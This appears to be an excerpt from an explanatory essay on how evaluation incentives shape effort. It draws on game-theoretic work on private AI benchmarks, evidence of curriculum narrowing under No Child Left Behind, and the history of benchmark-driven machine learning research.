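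Haupt and colleagues also audited multiple-choice benchmarks. HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, was about three times as noisy as the general-knowledge test MMLU after adjusting for difficulty. They judged value by which kinds of work 1,500 workers wanted AI to take on or help with. By that standard, at least one general-knowledge item beat every math item. The noise estimates come from models far smaller than today's best, and worker preferences leave out many people AI affects. The audit is therefore better as a demonstration of the method than as a ranking of benchmarks.

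### Private tests drawn at random

An evaluator can also hide from developers what will count. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, studied an agent who knows which of two tasks is easier and is tempted to concentrate on it. Hiding which task will earn more makes a cautious agent work on both, but it also exposes the agent to more risk.

Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, a NeurIPS paper, develop a related idea for AI benchmarks. Their evaluator acts in society's interest but doesn't know every task that matters, and the developer may know some that the evaluator doesn't. The game has three steps:

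1. The evaluator announces how it will select tasks and score them.
2. The developer chooses which model to build.
3. The evaluator selects the tasks, possibly at random, and publishes the score, which is the developer's whole payoff.

Society's payoff is the sum of μ(f)·f(θ) over all tasks, where f(θ) is how well model θ performs task f and μ(f) is how much the task matters, for instance how often people need it.

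Truong and colleagues prove that if an evaluator's knowledge is incomplete, no fixed list of published tasks can guarantee the best outcome for society. They take a model that the published score would not favor and suppose there is an unlisted task at which it excels. If that task is important enough, society would prefer this model, but the developer has no reason to build it. This is a worst-case result, and a leaderboard may do little harm if its missing tasks need the same skills as its published ones.

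Now suppose the evaluator keeps its list private and draws a single task from it at random. The developer does best by building the model with the highest expected score, given its beliefs about what the list might contain. Society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is then at most

4B × TV(μ, π)

where B is the largest difference any two models can have on one task and π is the developer's belief about how likely each task is to come up. TV is the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the developer's beliefs match what matters to society, the loss is zero. If 5% of the probability is in the wrong place, it is at most 0.2B. At 25% the formula gives B, which is the largest loss possible anyway, so beyond that point it guarantees nothing.

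An evaluator with a short list of safety problems to test can still get good results because the developer thinks the list may be longer. A company that knows its model handles some safety problem badly will work on that problem if it believes the test might cover it, even if the evaluator has never heard of it.

Keeping the list of evaluated tasks private gives developers a reason to work on behaviors that someone could plausibly test. It therefore helps more with behaviors that evaluators happen to have missed than with behaviors that are hard to evaluate. A developer can only anticipate tasks it knows about, so it gives no weight to problems nobody has noticed. And if it is confident that nobody can grade, say, the long-term effect of a chatbot's advice, it will expect the private list to omit that too.

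### How private tests wear out

The uncertainty also shrinks with use. A score based on one random task is too noisy for a leaderboard, and averaging over k tasks cuts the variance roughly by a factor of k. But each round then reveals k tasks, and the developer learns what the evaluator tends to pick. For a developer that knows all the tasks and starts with accurate beliefs about what matters, Truong and colleagues bound society's loss after t rounds by

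4B × kt / (kt + N)

where N is the number of tasks in the world. With N = 400, revealing one task a round for ten rounds limits the loss to about 0.1B. Revealing ten a round raises the limit to 0.8B.

To remedy this, the evaluator has to keep finding what it fails to measure and adding tasks to cover it. If it does so fast enough, the loss peaks and then declines. Truong and colleagues model this process by assuming that users complain about failures, and complain more about worse ones. That assumption seems reasonable for broken code, but it fits manipulation and flattery poorly, because a user may never notice being manipulated and may enjoy being flattered.

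They tested the theory in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. They estimated eight underlying skills from the results of 48 AI models on 13,542 questions, then built a world of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew only four of the skills and 90 of the tasks. The developer had a fixed capacity to divide among the skills, so improving one meant reducing another.

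When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer specialized in the skills those tasks covered, and the result fell short of the best outcome for society even when the evaluator published more tasks. When the evaluator picked a task at random and kept it private, a developer that knew about nearly all the skills and had enough sample tasks came close to that outcome. Randomness helped less when the developer knew about fewer skills. Over 200 rounds, society's loss kept growing if the evaluator never added tasks, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round.

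The simulated developers behave as the theory assumes, so the simulation shows the size and direction of the effects inside the model, but not whether real companies respond this way. Real evaluators are also slow to correct themselves. Stanford's HELM leaderboard added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, according to Truong and colleagues, while other researchers produced hundreds a year.

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) concluded that announcing exactly what a test will contain is better than keeping it secret for people who find learning hard. Lazear compared tests to police patrols. If drivers don't know where the police are and the chance of a fine is low everywhere, they may speed everywhere. By the same reasoning, a developer that finds a behavior very expensive to train might ignore a small chance of a private test but respond to a published one.

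### The other people developers answer to

In the game, a developer cares only about its score. Real developers also want to keep customers, avoid trouble with regulators and protect their reputations, and many of their employees care about how the models behave. Each of these motives can give an unmeasured behavior a positive weight, which makes developers less likely to exclude it completely.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates several of these pressures. The simulation has six AI developers, 51 groups of consumers, a regulator, funders and news media. Consumers choose products partly by benchmark scores, but their satisfaction depends on what a model can do. Safety failures lead to bad press and regulatory action. In one example run, a critical incident reduced the leading developer's market share by 36 percentage points in a single round. Developers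 in that run put between about 10% and 44% of their budgets into safety, although the benchmarks gave safety less weight than consumers did later in the run.

This shows how outside pressure can keep spending on a weakly scored behavior well above zero. It isn't evidence that this happens in practice, because the researchers gave every developer a separate safety budget and made safety spending reduce incidents.

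The simulation's results for private tests are also less encouraging. Moving from fully public to fully private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on three. One of the three was clinical reasoning, where the private version gave less credit for medical knowledge and more for general reasoning, at which the developers were already strong. In runs where simple rules controlled the developers, at least 93% of the change came from scoring the same abilities differently, and the developers barely changed what they trained. This suggests that a private benchmark can look more accurate without broadening anyone's training. It doesn't refute the theorem about random tasks, because Dave and colleagues didn't tell the simulated developers to prepare for hidden tests.

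Developers have a commercial reason to improve only the behaviors that customers notice, and customers sometimes reward the wrong ones. If people return more often to a chatbot that flatters them, a developer that answers to users has less reason to make it candid.

A weak safety requirement can also make an AI product less safe than no requirement at all, according to *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). The paper analyzes a hypothetical case in which one company makes a general-purpose model and a second adapts it for a particular use. If the requirement applies only to the second company, the first can invest very little in safety because it knows the second will have to reach the minimum anyway.

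Developers also can't always rely on a neutral evaluator to tell them what society wants. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that private incentives produce too few independent benchmarks and too many that favor their makers, and that the reward for influencing a benchmark rises with its stakes. A company that can shape the test can make itself look good more easily that way than by improving an unmeasured behavior.

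For behaviors that no customer, regulator or journalist can observe, most of the weight has to come from the developer's own values. If OpenAI keeps its promise to block launches on qualitative signals, such behaviors get some weight even without a reliable score. But a small weight may produce little work. In the square-root illustration, a behavior with a weight of 0.5 competing with one weighted 3 gets about 3% of the effort, which an outsider could easily mistake for none.

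## What high-stakes tests did to teaching

In January 2002, eleven years after Holmstrom and Milgrom used teachers to introduce the multitask model, President George W. Bush signed the No Child Left Behind Act, which punished schools for low scores in some subjects but not others. According to Education Next (2022), the law required states to test reading and math in grades 3 through 8 and at least once in high school, rate schools on the results, and raise their targets over time. Schools had to meet the targets overall and for groups such as students from poor families. A school that kept failing had to pay for tutoring and let students transfer, and the state could eventually restructure or close it.

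The law's science requirements were much weaker. States had to test science in only three grades, starting in 2007–08, and most never counted the scores against schools. The law required no tests in social studies, art or music.

Congress decided which subjects schools had to test, so reverse causation is a much smaller problem here than in the evidence from AI companies. In 2006, for example, third-grade teachers had a required reading test but no required social studies test. The law reached every state at once, which left no unaffected schools for comparison. But it changed some states much more than others, because many already had similar systems and a few also chose to count science. Researchers have used both differences to estimate the tests' effects.

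### Where the time went

The Center on Education Policy's *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools* (2008) reports on a survey of officials in 349 districts in the winter of 2006–07. Since 2001–02, 62% of districts had added elementary school time for reading, math or both, and 44% of all districts had done so while cutting time for something else. Districts that added reading time added an average of 141 minutes a week, and those that added math time added 89. Districts that cut social studies time cut an average of 76 minutes a week, about a third of the total, and those that cut science time cut 75.

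The Center also states that, of the districts that both added and cut time, 53% cut social studies by at least 75 minutes a week and 53% cut science by as much. This probably overstates how common large cuts were, because each 53% seems to be a share of only the districts that cut that subject. The Center's breakdown by size of cut adds up to 100% for each subject, with no entry for districts that didn't cut it. Since 36% of all districts cut social studies and 28% cut science, about 19% of all districts would have cut social studies by 75 minutes or more a week, and about 15% would have cut science by that much.

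Federal surveys approached the question differently. They asked teachers of grades 1 to 4 how many hours a week they spent on each subject, and had done so since long before the law. The National Center for Education Statistics, or NCES, gives these averages:

| School year | English | Math | Social studies | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–88 | 11.0 | 4.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1990–91 | 10.5 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
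| 1993–94 | 10.9 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1999–2000 | 10.9 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 2003–04 | 11.6 | 5.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 2007–08 | 11.7 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2011–12 | 11.4 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 2015–16 | 10.3 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

These declines roughly agree with the district figures. They are far smaller than 75 minutes a week because they average the minority of districts that made deep cuts with the majority that didn't. If 28% of districts cut science by an average of 75 minutes and the rest left it alone, the average cut across all districts is 21 minutes. Teachers reported that science lost 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes, between 1999–2000 and 2007–08. The same calculation for social studies gives 27 minutes, compared with 36 in the teacher surveys.

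The sources are less consistent about where the time went. The district answers imply about 40 extra minutes of math a week across all districts, while teachers reported slightly less math in 2007–08 than in 1999–2000. Officials may have described what they had scheduled rather than what teachers taught. The Center also asked them to recall a controversial law's effects over five years, which may have made them more likely to remember changes that fit the controversy.

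The starting year heavily affects how much of the decline one can blame on the law. Time spent on science fell by 0.7 hours between 1993–94 and 2003–04, and more than half of that came before 2000. Social studies fell by 0.5 hours over the same period, nearly all of it after 1999–2000. But 1993–94 was an unusually good year for science. NCES (2007) points out that it was the only survey year up to then in which science got as much time as social studies. Science got 2.6 hours in both 1987–88 and 1999–2000, so if one starts from 1987–88, the whole decline came after 1999–2000. Testing may also have caused some of the fall in the 1990s, because states were introducing their own testing systems then.

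The untested subjects lost time, but none came close to disappearing from the average classroom. In 2007–08, at the height of the law, a typical teacher of these grades still spent more than two hours a week each on science and social studies.

### The effect of the law itself

Trends alone can't separate the law's effects from those of everything else that happened in those years. *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices* (Dee, Jacob and Schwartz, 2012) therefore compares states that already punished schools for poor results with states that had no such system until the law required one. Illinois had punished schools since 1992–93 and Texas since 1994–95. If this kind of testing changes how teachers spend their time, the change after 2002 should be larger in states that were new to it.

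The researchers compared how far each state moved from its earlier trend, and gave more weight to the law in states that had gone longer without such a system. They used four rounds of the federal teacher survey, two from before the law and two from after, with about 27,000 responses on the use of time. Their estimates give the law's effect by 2008 in a state with no earlier system, relative to a state that started its own in 1997.

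Reading and math's combined share of the time teachers spent on the four core subjects rose by 3.6 percentage points from about 74%, or roughly 45 minutes a week. Science lost 1.7 points from a base of 12.5 (about 22 minutes a week), and social studies lost 1.9 from a base of 13.7 (about 25 minutes), so each lost about a seventh of its time. The estimate for social studies is fairly precise, but the one for science only just differs from zero by a lenient standard. The losses in minutes are close to the averages that the district survey implies. The two sets of figures are only loosely comparable, because the state comparison leaves out any effect the law had everywhere, but it is reassuring that such different methods give similar answers.

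Spending at schools under pressure rose by about $570 per student, and teachers' pay rose too, but the school day didn't get longer. Total time on the core subjects didn't change, and science and social studies lost minutes.

The estimates have some weaknesses. When Dee and colleagues applied their method to household income in the survey years, the law appeared to raise it, which suggests that some other difference between the states was affecting the results. But adjusting for income barely changed the estimates of teaching time. States that expected to gain most from testing may also have adopted it early, in which case the comparison understates the typical effect.

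Teaching hours are a much better measure of what schools focus on than of what students learn. Most of the extra time went to reading, but earlier work by Dee and Jacob had found that the law raised fourth-grade math scores by 0.23 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on fourth-grade reading.

### States that counted science

If schools cut science time because science scores didn't count, science should get more time in states that count them. Judson (2013), in *The Relationship Between Time Allocated for Science in Elementary Schools*, sorted the states by how they used science scores. Five (Kentucky, New York, South Carolina, Tennessee and Utah) had to include fourth-grade science in a formula that could bring rewards or penalties. Six others counted science more weakly, for example by letting schools choose it from a list of options or by using scores from other grades. The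 remaining 39 didn't count it at all.

In 2009, 35.4% of fourth-grade teachers in the five states spent at least four hours a week on science, compared with 15.7% in the states that didn't count it. The states with weaker rules fell in between, at 21.1%, though the difference from either group could be due to chance. The pattern was much the same in 2005. Teachers in all three groups spent similar amounts of time on reading and math, so counting science apparently didn't take time from those subjects. Some of the time may have come from social studies, art or recess, which Judson did not look at. With only five states in the main group, Judson could also have missed moderate differences in reading or math.

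This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to get a neglected subject taught more by measuring it, but it doesn't prove that counting science caused the difference. A state where people care about science may both teach more of it and decide to count it. No state-level figures exist from before the law, so Judson couldn't check whether the five states had always taught more science.

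Between 2005 and 2009, the share of teachers giving science at least four hours rose by more than three points even in states that didn't count science. Science tests became compulsory in that period, so perhaps a test has some effect without penalties, but the gap between these states and those that counted science remained large. Judson's earlier work had found that states that counted science got better fourth-grade science scores but not better eighth-grade ones. Incentives plausibly matter less in eighth grade because science usually has its own class with a fixed slot in the timetable, while a fourth-grade teacher can take half an hour from science on any afternoon.

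Many elementary teachers had avoided science well before the law because they didn't know the material or felt unsure about teaching it, so tests were not the only reason science was vulnerable. When the law gave these teachers a reason to spend more time on reading, they may have been happy to take that time from science.

### Scores in untested subjects

The evidence on scores in the untested subjects is surprisingly good, given that those subjects lost teaching time. Each state chose its own tests and pass marks, so a school in danger of failing in one state could be very similar to a school in another state that was almost certain to pass. *Under Pressure* (Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz, 2011) compares students in such schools on separate reading, math and science tests that had no consequences for anyone.

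Students in schools at moderate risk of failing scored 0.07 standard deviations higher in reading than students in schools that were safe from failing. They also scored 0.04 higher in math and 0.05 higher in science, but those two differences could be due to chance. They enjoyed learning no less. Only schools with very little hope of meeting the targets moved time away from science and social studies. In the published version of the study, Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz (2014) also report positive or neutral effects on achievement in all three subjects, along with a shift from whole-class teaching to specialist teachers in the tested subjects.

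Florida gave each school a grade from A to F, based mainly on reading and math, and also ran a science test that carried no consequences. *Building on the Basics* (Winters, Wagner and colleagues, 2008), a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, compared schools just below the cutoff for an F with schools just above it, a method called regression discontinuity. The two groups closely resemble each other, so a sudden difference in their later results is probably due to the grade. After a year, the F had raised science scores by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 53rd percentile. The gain was similar to the one in reading and apparently smaller than the one in math.

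A student who reads better can learn more from a science lesson and better understand the questions on a science test. Winters and colleagues found some evidence that gains in reading and math accounted for most of the improvement in science. Another possible explanation, based on the model in *Under Pressure*, is that a school can respond to pressure with resources that help every subject, such as more effort from its teachers. Untenured teachers in the tested grades did work longer hours than their peers.

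*Social Studies and Science Get Short Shrift in Elementary Schools* (Schwartz, 2024) describes a 2020 Fordham Institute study in which students who got an extra 30 minutes of social studies a day in grades 1 to 5 did better on reading tests, even after adjusting for how well they read in kindergarten. If the extra social studies caused the improvement, some schools hurt their reading scores by cutting the subject.

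These results are consistent with the lost teaching time. The Florida study compares failing schools with barely passing ones, and *Under Pressure* compares schools at risk with safe ones, but all these schools were already subject to the tests. Neither study can detect a loss that affected them all equally. Both also cover short periods, and a year or two of reduced science teaching might do little harm that a test could detect. An F probably also brought a school extra help and attention.

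McREL, an education research organization, summarizes a study by Ballou and Springer that found science and social studies scores rising as fast as reading and math scores in Virginia and South Carolina. McREL calls the evidence conclusive, but neither state is a good test of whether schools neglect subjects they aren't judged on. Virginia had counted science and social studies towards schools' accreditation since 1998, and Judson lists South Carolina among the states that counted science. Even in these states, Ballou and Springer found that reading displaced other subjects in the elementary schools at highest risk.

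Together, the studies make it unlikely that testing reading and math severely damaged science learning. They don't show whether science learning would have improved more if it had kept the teaching time it lost. History and geography may have fared worse than science, but this is harder to check because far fewer researchers had scores for them.

### Narrowing within the tested subjects

Curriculum narrowing, the shift of teaching towards what is on the test, also happens within a single subject. A state's math standards list far more than an annual exam can cover. *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era* (2014) analyzed individual test questions in three states and found that the exams predictably emphasized some standards and left out others. A few standards usually accounted for a large fraction of the points. Students did better on questions about standards that had carried more points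 in earlier years, which suggests that teachers had noticed the pattern.

Suppose a state has 40 math standards and a 50-point exam, and five of the standards reliably account for 25 of the points. Each of those five is worth 5 points, while each of the other 35 is worth 0.7 on average. A week spent on one of the five therefore raises scores about seven times as much as a week spent on one of the others, so teachers have a strong temptation to concentrate on those five, even if every standard matters equally for a student's education.

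*The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (Shepard, 2003) describes a 1991 experiment that tested whether such gains were real. In a large urban school system with high-stakes tests, Shepard and her colleagues gave random groups of students other tests of the same subjects. In math, students did about eight months worse on a different standardized test than on the one their school prepared them for. They did seven months worse on a test that covered the same content objective by objective but used different question formats. In reading, they did three months worse on both.

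Shepard illustrates the problem with a third-grade exam question that asked students to circle one-third of three ice cream cones. The district's practice materials had them circle one-third of three umbrellas. Students who had practiced only this could often answer the exam question but could not circle two-thirds of nine Popsicle sticks.

This is Goodhart's law, but the tests also led teachers to neglect other work. Other researchers whom Shepard cites found that teachers gave up essay tests, real books and long projects to make classwork more like the exam. Practicing a narrow test format leaves less time for the rest of the subject.

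A pass mark can also lead schools to concentrate on particular students. Schools got credit for students who passed, so they had more to gain from helping a student just below the line than one far below it. In a 2005 RAND study that Dee and colleagues describe, educators in three states reported focusing on these "bubble kids." Reback and colleagues looked for the effect in scores on separate tests and didn't find it, so the practice may have been less common, or less effective, than the reports suggest.

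The form of the test makes a big difference to teaching. *High-Stakes Testing and Curricular Control* (Au, 2007) reviewed 49 studies based on interviews and classroom observation. Teachers narrowed what they taught in 34 studies (69%) and broadened it in 14 (29%). Seven studies found both, and two found no change. In 24 studies, teachers broke knowledge into smaller, test-sized pieces, while in ten they connected it more.

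New York's history exam, for example, included an essay based on historical documents, and several studies found teachers there teaching students to read such documents critically. Writing exams in some other states rewarded a rigid five-paragraph format, and teachers taught that format. So a test can widen teaching if preparing for it requires the skills people care about.

The 29% includes cases where a tested subject spread into an untested one. Au counted it as broadening when social studies teachers added reading and writing practice because the state tested writing but not social studies. Most of the broadening added literacy skills or other test content in this way. Au also notes that researchers mostly chose to study classrooms where something had changed, so the percentages don't measure how often testing narrows teaching in general.

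In the early 1990s, some policymakers supported broader exams built on extended tasks, partly to stop schools from teaching to narrow tests. According to Shepard, they gave up because such exams were expensive and hard to score reliably. She argues that these exams can be as reliable as multiple choice, but only with more tasks and better-trained scorers, and many states preferred cheaper tests that they could give to every student every year. Of all the evidence from schools, this comes closest to showing an effect of ease of evaluation, because the cost of grading determined which kind of test states used, and the test then influenced what teachers taught.

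### When the pressure eased

If testing had only pushed the other subjects aside, they might have recovered once the pressure fell. The Obama administration began exempting states from parts of the law in 2011, and in 2015 Congress replaced the law with one that let states combine test scores with measures such as student engagement. States then singled out far fewer schools for improvement.

Teaching time for science did not recover. In a 2012 national survey, teachers of kindergarten through third grade spent 19 minutes a day on science and 89 on reading (Robelen, *STEM Studies*, 2013). In the next survey in the series, from 2018, they spent 18 minutes on science and again 89 on reading (Education Week, *STEM Education*, 2019). Only 17% of classes in these grades had science on all or most days throughout the year. The 2015–16 federal survey also found the least time spent on science and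 social studies since 1987–88. But that survey was new, and time for English also fell by more than an hour in it, so reading can't have taken the missing time.

Reading and math kept their privileged position after 2011, since most of the states that got exemptions still left other subjects out of their formulas. Schools had also had a decade to settle into new timetables. Testing may still not have been the main cause. A 2023 RAND survey, cited in Schwartz's article on elementary schools, found that only half of elementary principals had a published social studies curriculum for kindergarten through fifth grade. Social studies teachers also got less evaluation and training than reading and math teachers. A school that wants to bring back a neglected subject has to rebuild its curriculum, training and evaluation first.

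Neglected subjects are also harder to track. Most studies of learning loss during the pandemic covered reading and math, because those were the subjects with data. Researchers know much less about what happened in science and social studies.

The newest evidence on the tested subjects is an analysis of district scores representing about 35 million students, described in *The U.S. Is in a ‘Learning Recession.’ Is NCLB’s End to Blame?* (Schwartz, 2026). Math scores in grades 3 through 8 began to fall in 2013, long before the pandemic, and reading scores first stalled and then fell. The researchers think weaker accountability may be partly to blame, along with social media and absenteeism. One of them, Thomas Kane of Harvard, is confident that test-based accountability helped while scores were rising but says it is harder to tell whether its decline contributed to the fall.

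The timing fits, but it is weak evidence because so many other things changed in those years. If the researchers are right, loosening the rules led students to learn somewhat less reading and math but no more science. That would be hard to reconcile with a simple trade-off in which untested subjects gain whatever tested subjects lose.

### From schools to AI developers

The school evidence fits the smaller-share version of the claim much better than the exclusion version. Schools faced possible closure over reading and math but no comparable threat over social studies, yet the best estimate is that social studies lost only about a seventh of its time. An AI developer judged by its benchmark scores will probably also spend less on behaviors that nobody scores, but there is little reason to expect it to drop them altogether. Schools also delayed some teaching. Some classrooms in Shepard's review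 prepared for the test from September to March and only then turned to material such as Shakespeare.

The results on science suggest that attaching consequences to a neglected behavior's score could help more than just publishing it. For an AI company, that is roughly the difference between letting a bad result block a launch and tracking the behavior on a dashboard. The design of the score also matters, because if a developer replaces careful human judgment of, say, medical advice with a simple checklist, the model may learn to satisfy the checklist, much as students learned to circle ice cream cones.

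But the subjects that lost time in schools were not especially hard to evaluate. States can write multiple-choice tests for science or geography as they do for math, and several did. Art and music are much harder to grade, but only 16% of districts cut time for them, while 36% cut time for social studies. The school studies therefore mostly measure what happens to work that doesn't count, for whatever reason. Applying them to hard-to-evaluate behaviors requires assuming that those behaviors don't count because they are hard to evaluate. The abandoned performance exams of the 1990s support that assumption, but they are a single episode.

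A school day also has a fixed length, so more time for reading means less time for something else, but AI developers can hire more people and buy more computing power. Suppose a developer spends 12.5% of a budget of 100 on hard-to-evaluate behaviors, matching science's share of core teaching time before the law, and that share then falls to 10.8%, as science's did. If the budget meanwhile grows by half, spending on those behaviors rises from 12.5 to 16.2. A smaller share can therefore mean more total work, and at a company growing quickly it probably does. Some conflicts remain, because senior researchers have limited hours, models have release dates, and training that improves one behavior can make another worse.

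Teachers also kept teaching untested subjects out of habit or professional duty, or because parents expected it. Reinforcement learning has no equivalent, so only the people who design the training can protect a behavior that the reward leaves out. The loss of a seventh might therefore understate the loss in a single training run, even if it is a reasonable guide to how a company divides its staff.

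Finally, Congress and the states imposed the tests on schools, while AI developers choose many of their own. A developer that notices a neglected behavior can add a test for it the next month, which a third-grade teacher could not do. It can also pick tests on which it already does well, or decline to build one that would embarrass it. Because schools had no such choice, they provide cleaner evidence than AI companies do, but that evidence can't show which tests a developer will choose. Academic researchers also shape the selection, since they create many of the benchmarks developers compete on and have their own reasons to prefer problems that are easy to score.

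## How machine learning research chooses problems it can score

Academic researchers came to rely on automatic scores partly because the scores helped them get funding. AI had a "funding winter" in the mid-1980s, according to *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning. Researchers had often promised more than they could deliver, and many government agencies and companies hesitated to fund further research. Charles Wayne, a program manager at the US military research agency DARPA, proposed stricter evaluation as a way to restore funding. He had the National Institute of Standards and Technology create shared datasets of recorded speech, and judged the program by how well its systems recognized that speech.

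One early dataset, TIMIT, contains about five hours of speech, with 630 people reading ten sentences each. It already had the split that modern benchmarks use, with one part for training a system and another for testing it. A common score for speech recognition is the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of words the system gets wrong, leaves out and adds, and N is the number of words the speaker said. One TIMIT sentence is "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year." A system that hears "and" for "in" and misses "all" makes two errors in eleven words, a rate of 18%. Once people have transcribed the recordings, a computer can score any number of systems on them almost for free.

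Funders liked this because researchers couldn't hide a bad error rate behind a persuasive proposal. The computational linguist Kenneth Church, whom the chapter quotes, called Wayne's program "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and noted that it produced charts of progress that helped sell the research to sponsors. A talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (2011) describes DARPA's shared tasks as a protection against fraud that turned out to have other benefits, such as making it easier for newcomers to enter the field.

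Frequent scoring also made hill climbing possible, in which a researcher makes a small change to a system, keeps it if the score goes up, and repeats. Church recalls that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

The practice spread from speech to the rest of language research within about a decade. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) recall that evaluation sections were unusual in the early 1990s but standard ten years later. Church had helped found a workshop in 1993 to make room for data-driven work, and later admitted that "now there is no longer much room for anything else." This is a recollection rather than a count of papers, but it is somewhat more credible because Church wanted the change.

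Scoring revived a field that funders had largely given up on. At first it didn't take money away from unscored research, since there was little to take. But it also became a condition of funding. Church and Hestness think no other sort of program could have got funding at the time, at least in America.

### Crowding onto fewer datasets

By the 2010s most branches of machine learning had benchmark datasets of their own. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how unevenly researchers used them. They took their data from Papers With Code, a public catalog of papers and datasets, and sorted about 26,700 papers into 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis and face recognition. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if every paper uses the same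 one. If xᵢ is the number of uses of dataset i, n the number of datasets and x̄ the average number of uses, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Koch and colleagues multiplied the Gini coefficient, G, by n / (n − 1), where n is the number of datasets, to correct for small samples. If five datasets share 100 uses as 60, 15, 15, 5 and 5, G is 0.48 and the corrected figure is 0.60. The median task in 2020 also had a corrected figure of 0.60. For comparison, income in South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's figures, had a Gini of 0.63. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, the researchers found that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The rise was weaker in language tasks, where its size depended on the statistical model.

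Researchers crowd onto the same datasets even though others are available. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets were built specifically for that task, yet papers used datasets borrowed from other tasks about 58% of the time. Only 7.5% of papers on image generation tested their systems on a dataset made for image generation. Across the field, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

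Some of this concentration is healthy. Researchers can't easily compare two methods unless they test both on the same data, and only a few institutions can afford to build very large datasets. The study counts only papers that use a dataset, so its Gini coefficients can't show whether researchers neglect problems that have none, including any they abandoned because nobody could score them.

### What the scores leave out

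Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, looked instead at what researchers report when they do evaluate a model. They read 200 papers from leading conferences, half on language and half on computer vision, all from 2017 to 2021. All but five evaluated a machine learning model. Their counts for the other 195 are:

| What the paper reported | Papers | Share |
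|---|---|---|
| Results on test data resembling the training data | 175 | 90% |
| Results on test data of a different kind | 53 | 27% |
| A test of statistical significance | 31 | 16% |
| Error bars or similar | 26 | 13% |

None of the papers included an analysis of fairness, although the subject was already well known in the field. Few gave concrete examples of what their models did. The most common score was accuracy, which treats all mistakes alike. For example, a vision model for cars loses as much accuracy for missing a pedestrian on the sidewalk as for missing one who is crossing the road.

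Hutchinson and colleagues trace these gaps to six assumptions, among them that a model's effects on different people can be measured on one numerical scale, that all errors are equally bad, and that the test data resembles the data the model will process in use. They don't claim that researchers believe all this. Academic papers mostly compare learning methods, and accuracy on familiar data is a reasonable way to do that. The same scores become a problem when a company uses them to decide whether a model is fit for use in, say, a hospital.

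Difficulty of measurement explains only some of these omissions. It is hard to find a fair way to compare harms to different people, but any researcher could add error bars in a minute. For a model with 90% accuracy on 1,000 test examples, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about one percentage point. Yet 87% of the papers had no error bars. Researchers apparently leave out what reviewers don't ask for, whether or not it is hard to measure.

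Both studies describe a period before general-purpose chatbots. Developers now usually test one model on many benchmarks, so small communities with a favorite dataset are less typical than before. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, reviews some later findings. Akhtar and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that the best models commonly score near the maximum, after which researchers build new benchmarks. Singh and colleagues (2025) found that a handful of companies had benefited from undisclosed private testing on a leaderboard. Hao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 41 million research papers across the sciences and found that AI tools increase individual scientists' output while narrowing the range of topics scientists study collectively.

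Benchmarks therefore seem to stop being useful sooner than in the period Koch studied, but researchers replace them with other benchmarks. None of these findings directly measures how much work goes to problems without a score. The study of 41 million papers comes closest, but it covers scientists who use AI, who may narrow their topics for reasons that have little to do with benchmarks, such as the availability of data.

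### Turning a vague goal into a target

Before anyone can score a predictive model, someone has to decide what it should predict. A hospital may want to find patients with high "healthcare need," but its records have no column for that. A data scientist has to choose something the records do contain, such as the cost of a patient's care, as the target variable, the quantity the model learns to predict.

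For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they choose a target for a model to predict. In interviews of about an hour, they first discussed a past project, then worked on an invented one. For the invented project, they picked a target from a list and reconsidered it after seeing how well a model could predict each option. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with whatever materials are at hand.

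Textbooks on measurement recommend defining a concept, designing a measure of it, and only then collecting data. The interviewees mostly worked the other way round. They began with data that someone had collected for another purpose and adjusted the target until it was good enough. Guerdan and colleagues identify five ways of doing this:

| Strategy | What the data scientist does | Example |
|---|---|---|
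| Piggybacking | Reuses a target from an earlier project | A college grade average above 3.0, for an admissions model |
| Composing | Combines several outcomes | School grades compared with test scores, as a measure of "work ethic" |
| Swapping | Replaces one outcome with another | Kidney problems in place of heart problems |
| Bridging | Uses a cheap substitute and checks it against a trusted measure | Performance in an early software lesson, for reading ability |
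| Refining | Repeatedly adjusts the definition | Rules for identifying a disease in pets, revised 20 to 30 times |

The switch from heart to kidney problems shows most clearly how ease of prediction can change a goal. A researcher wanted to predict health complications in people with diabetes and began with a cardiovascular outcome. It proved hard to predict from the available data, so the researcher switched to a measure of kidney function, which was strongly related to the biological markers already in the dataset. Prediction became easier partly because the markers used as inputs were closely related to the definition of the outcome, so the model may have learned little about how the disease would develop. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a new prediction method, but would have worried more about it in a model for clinical use.

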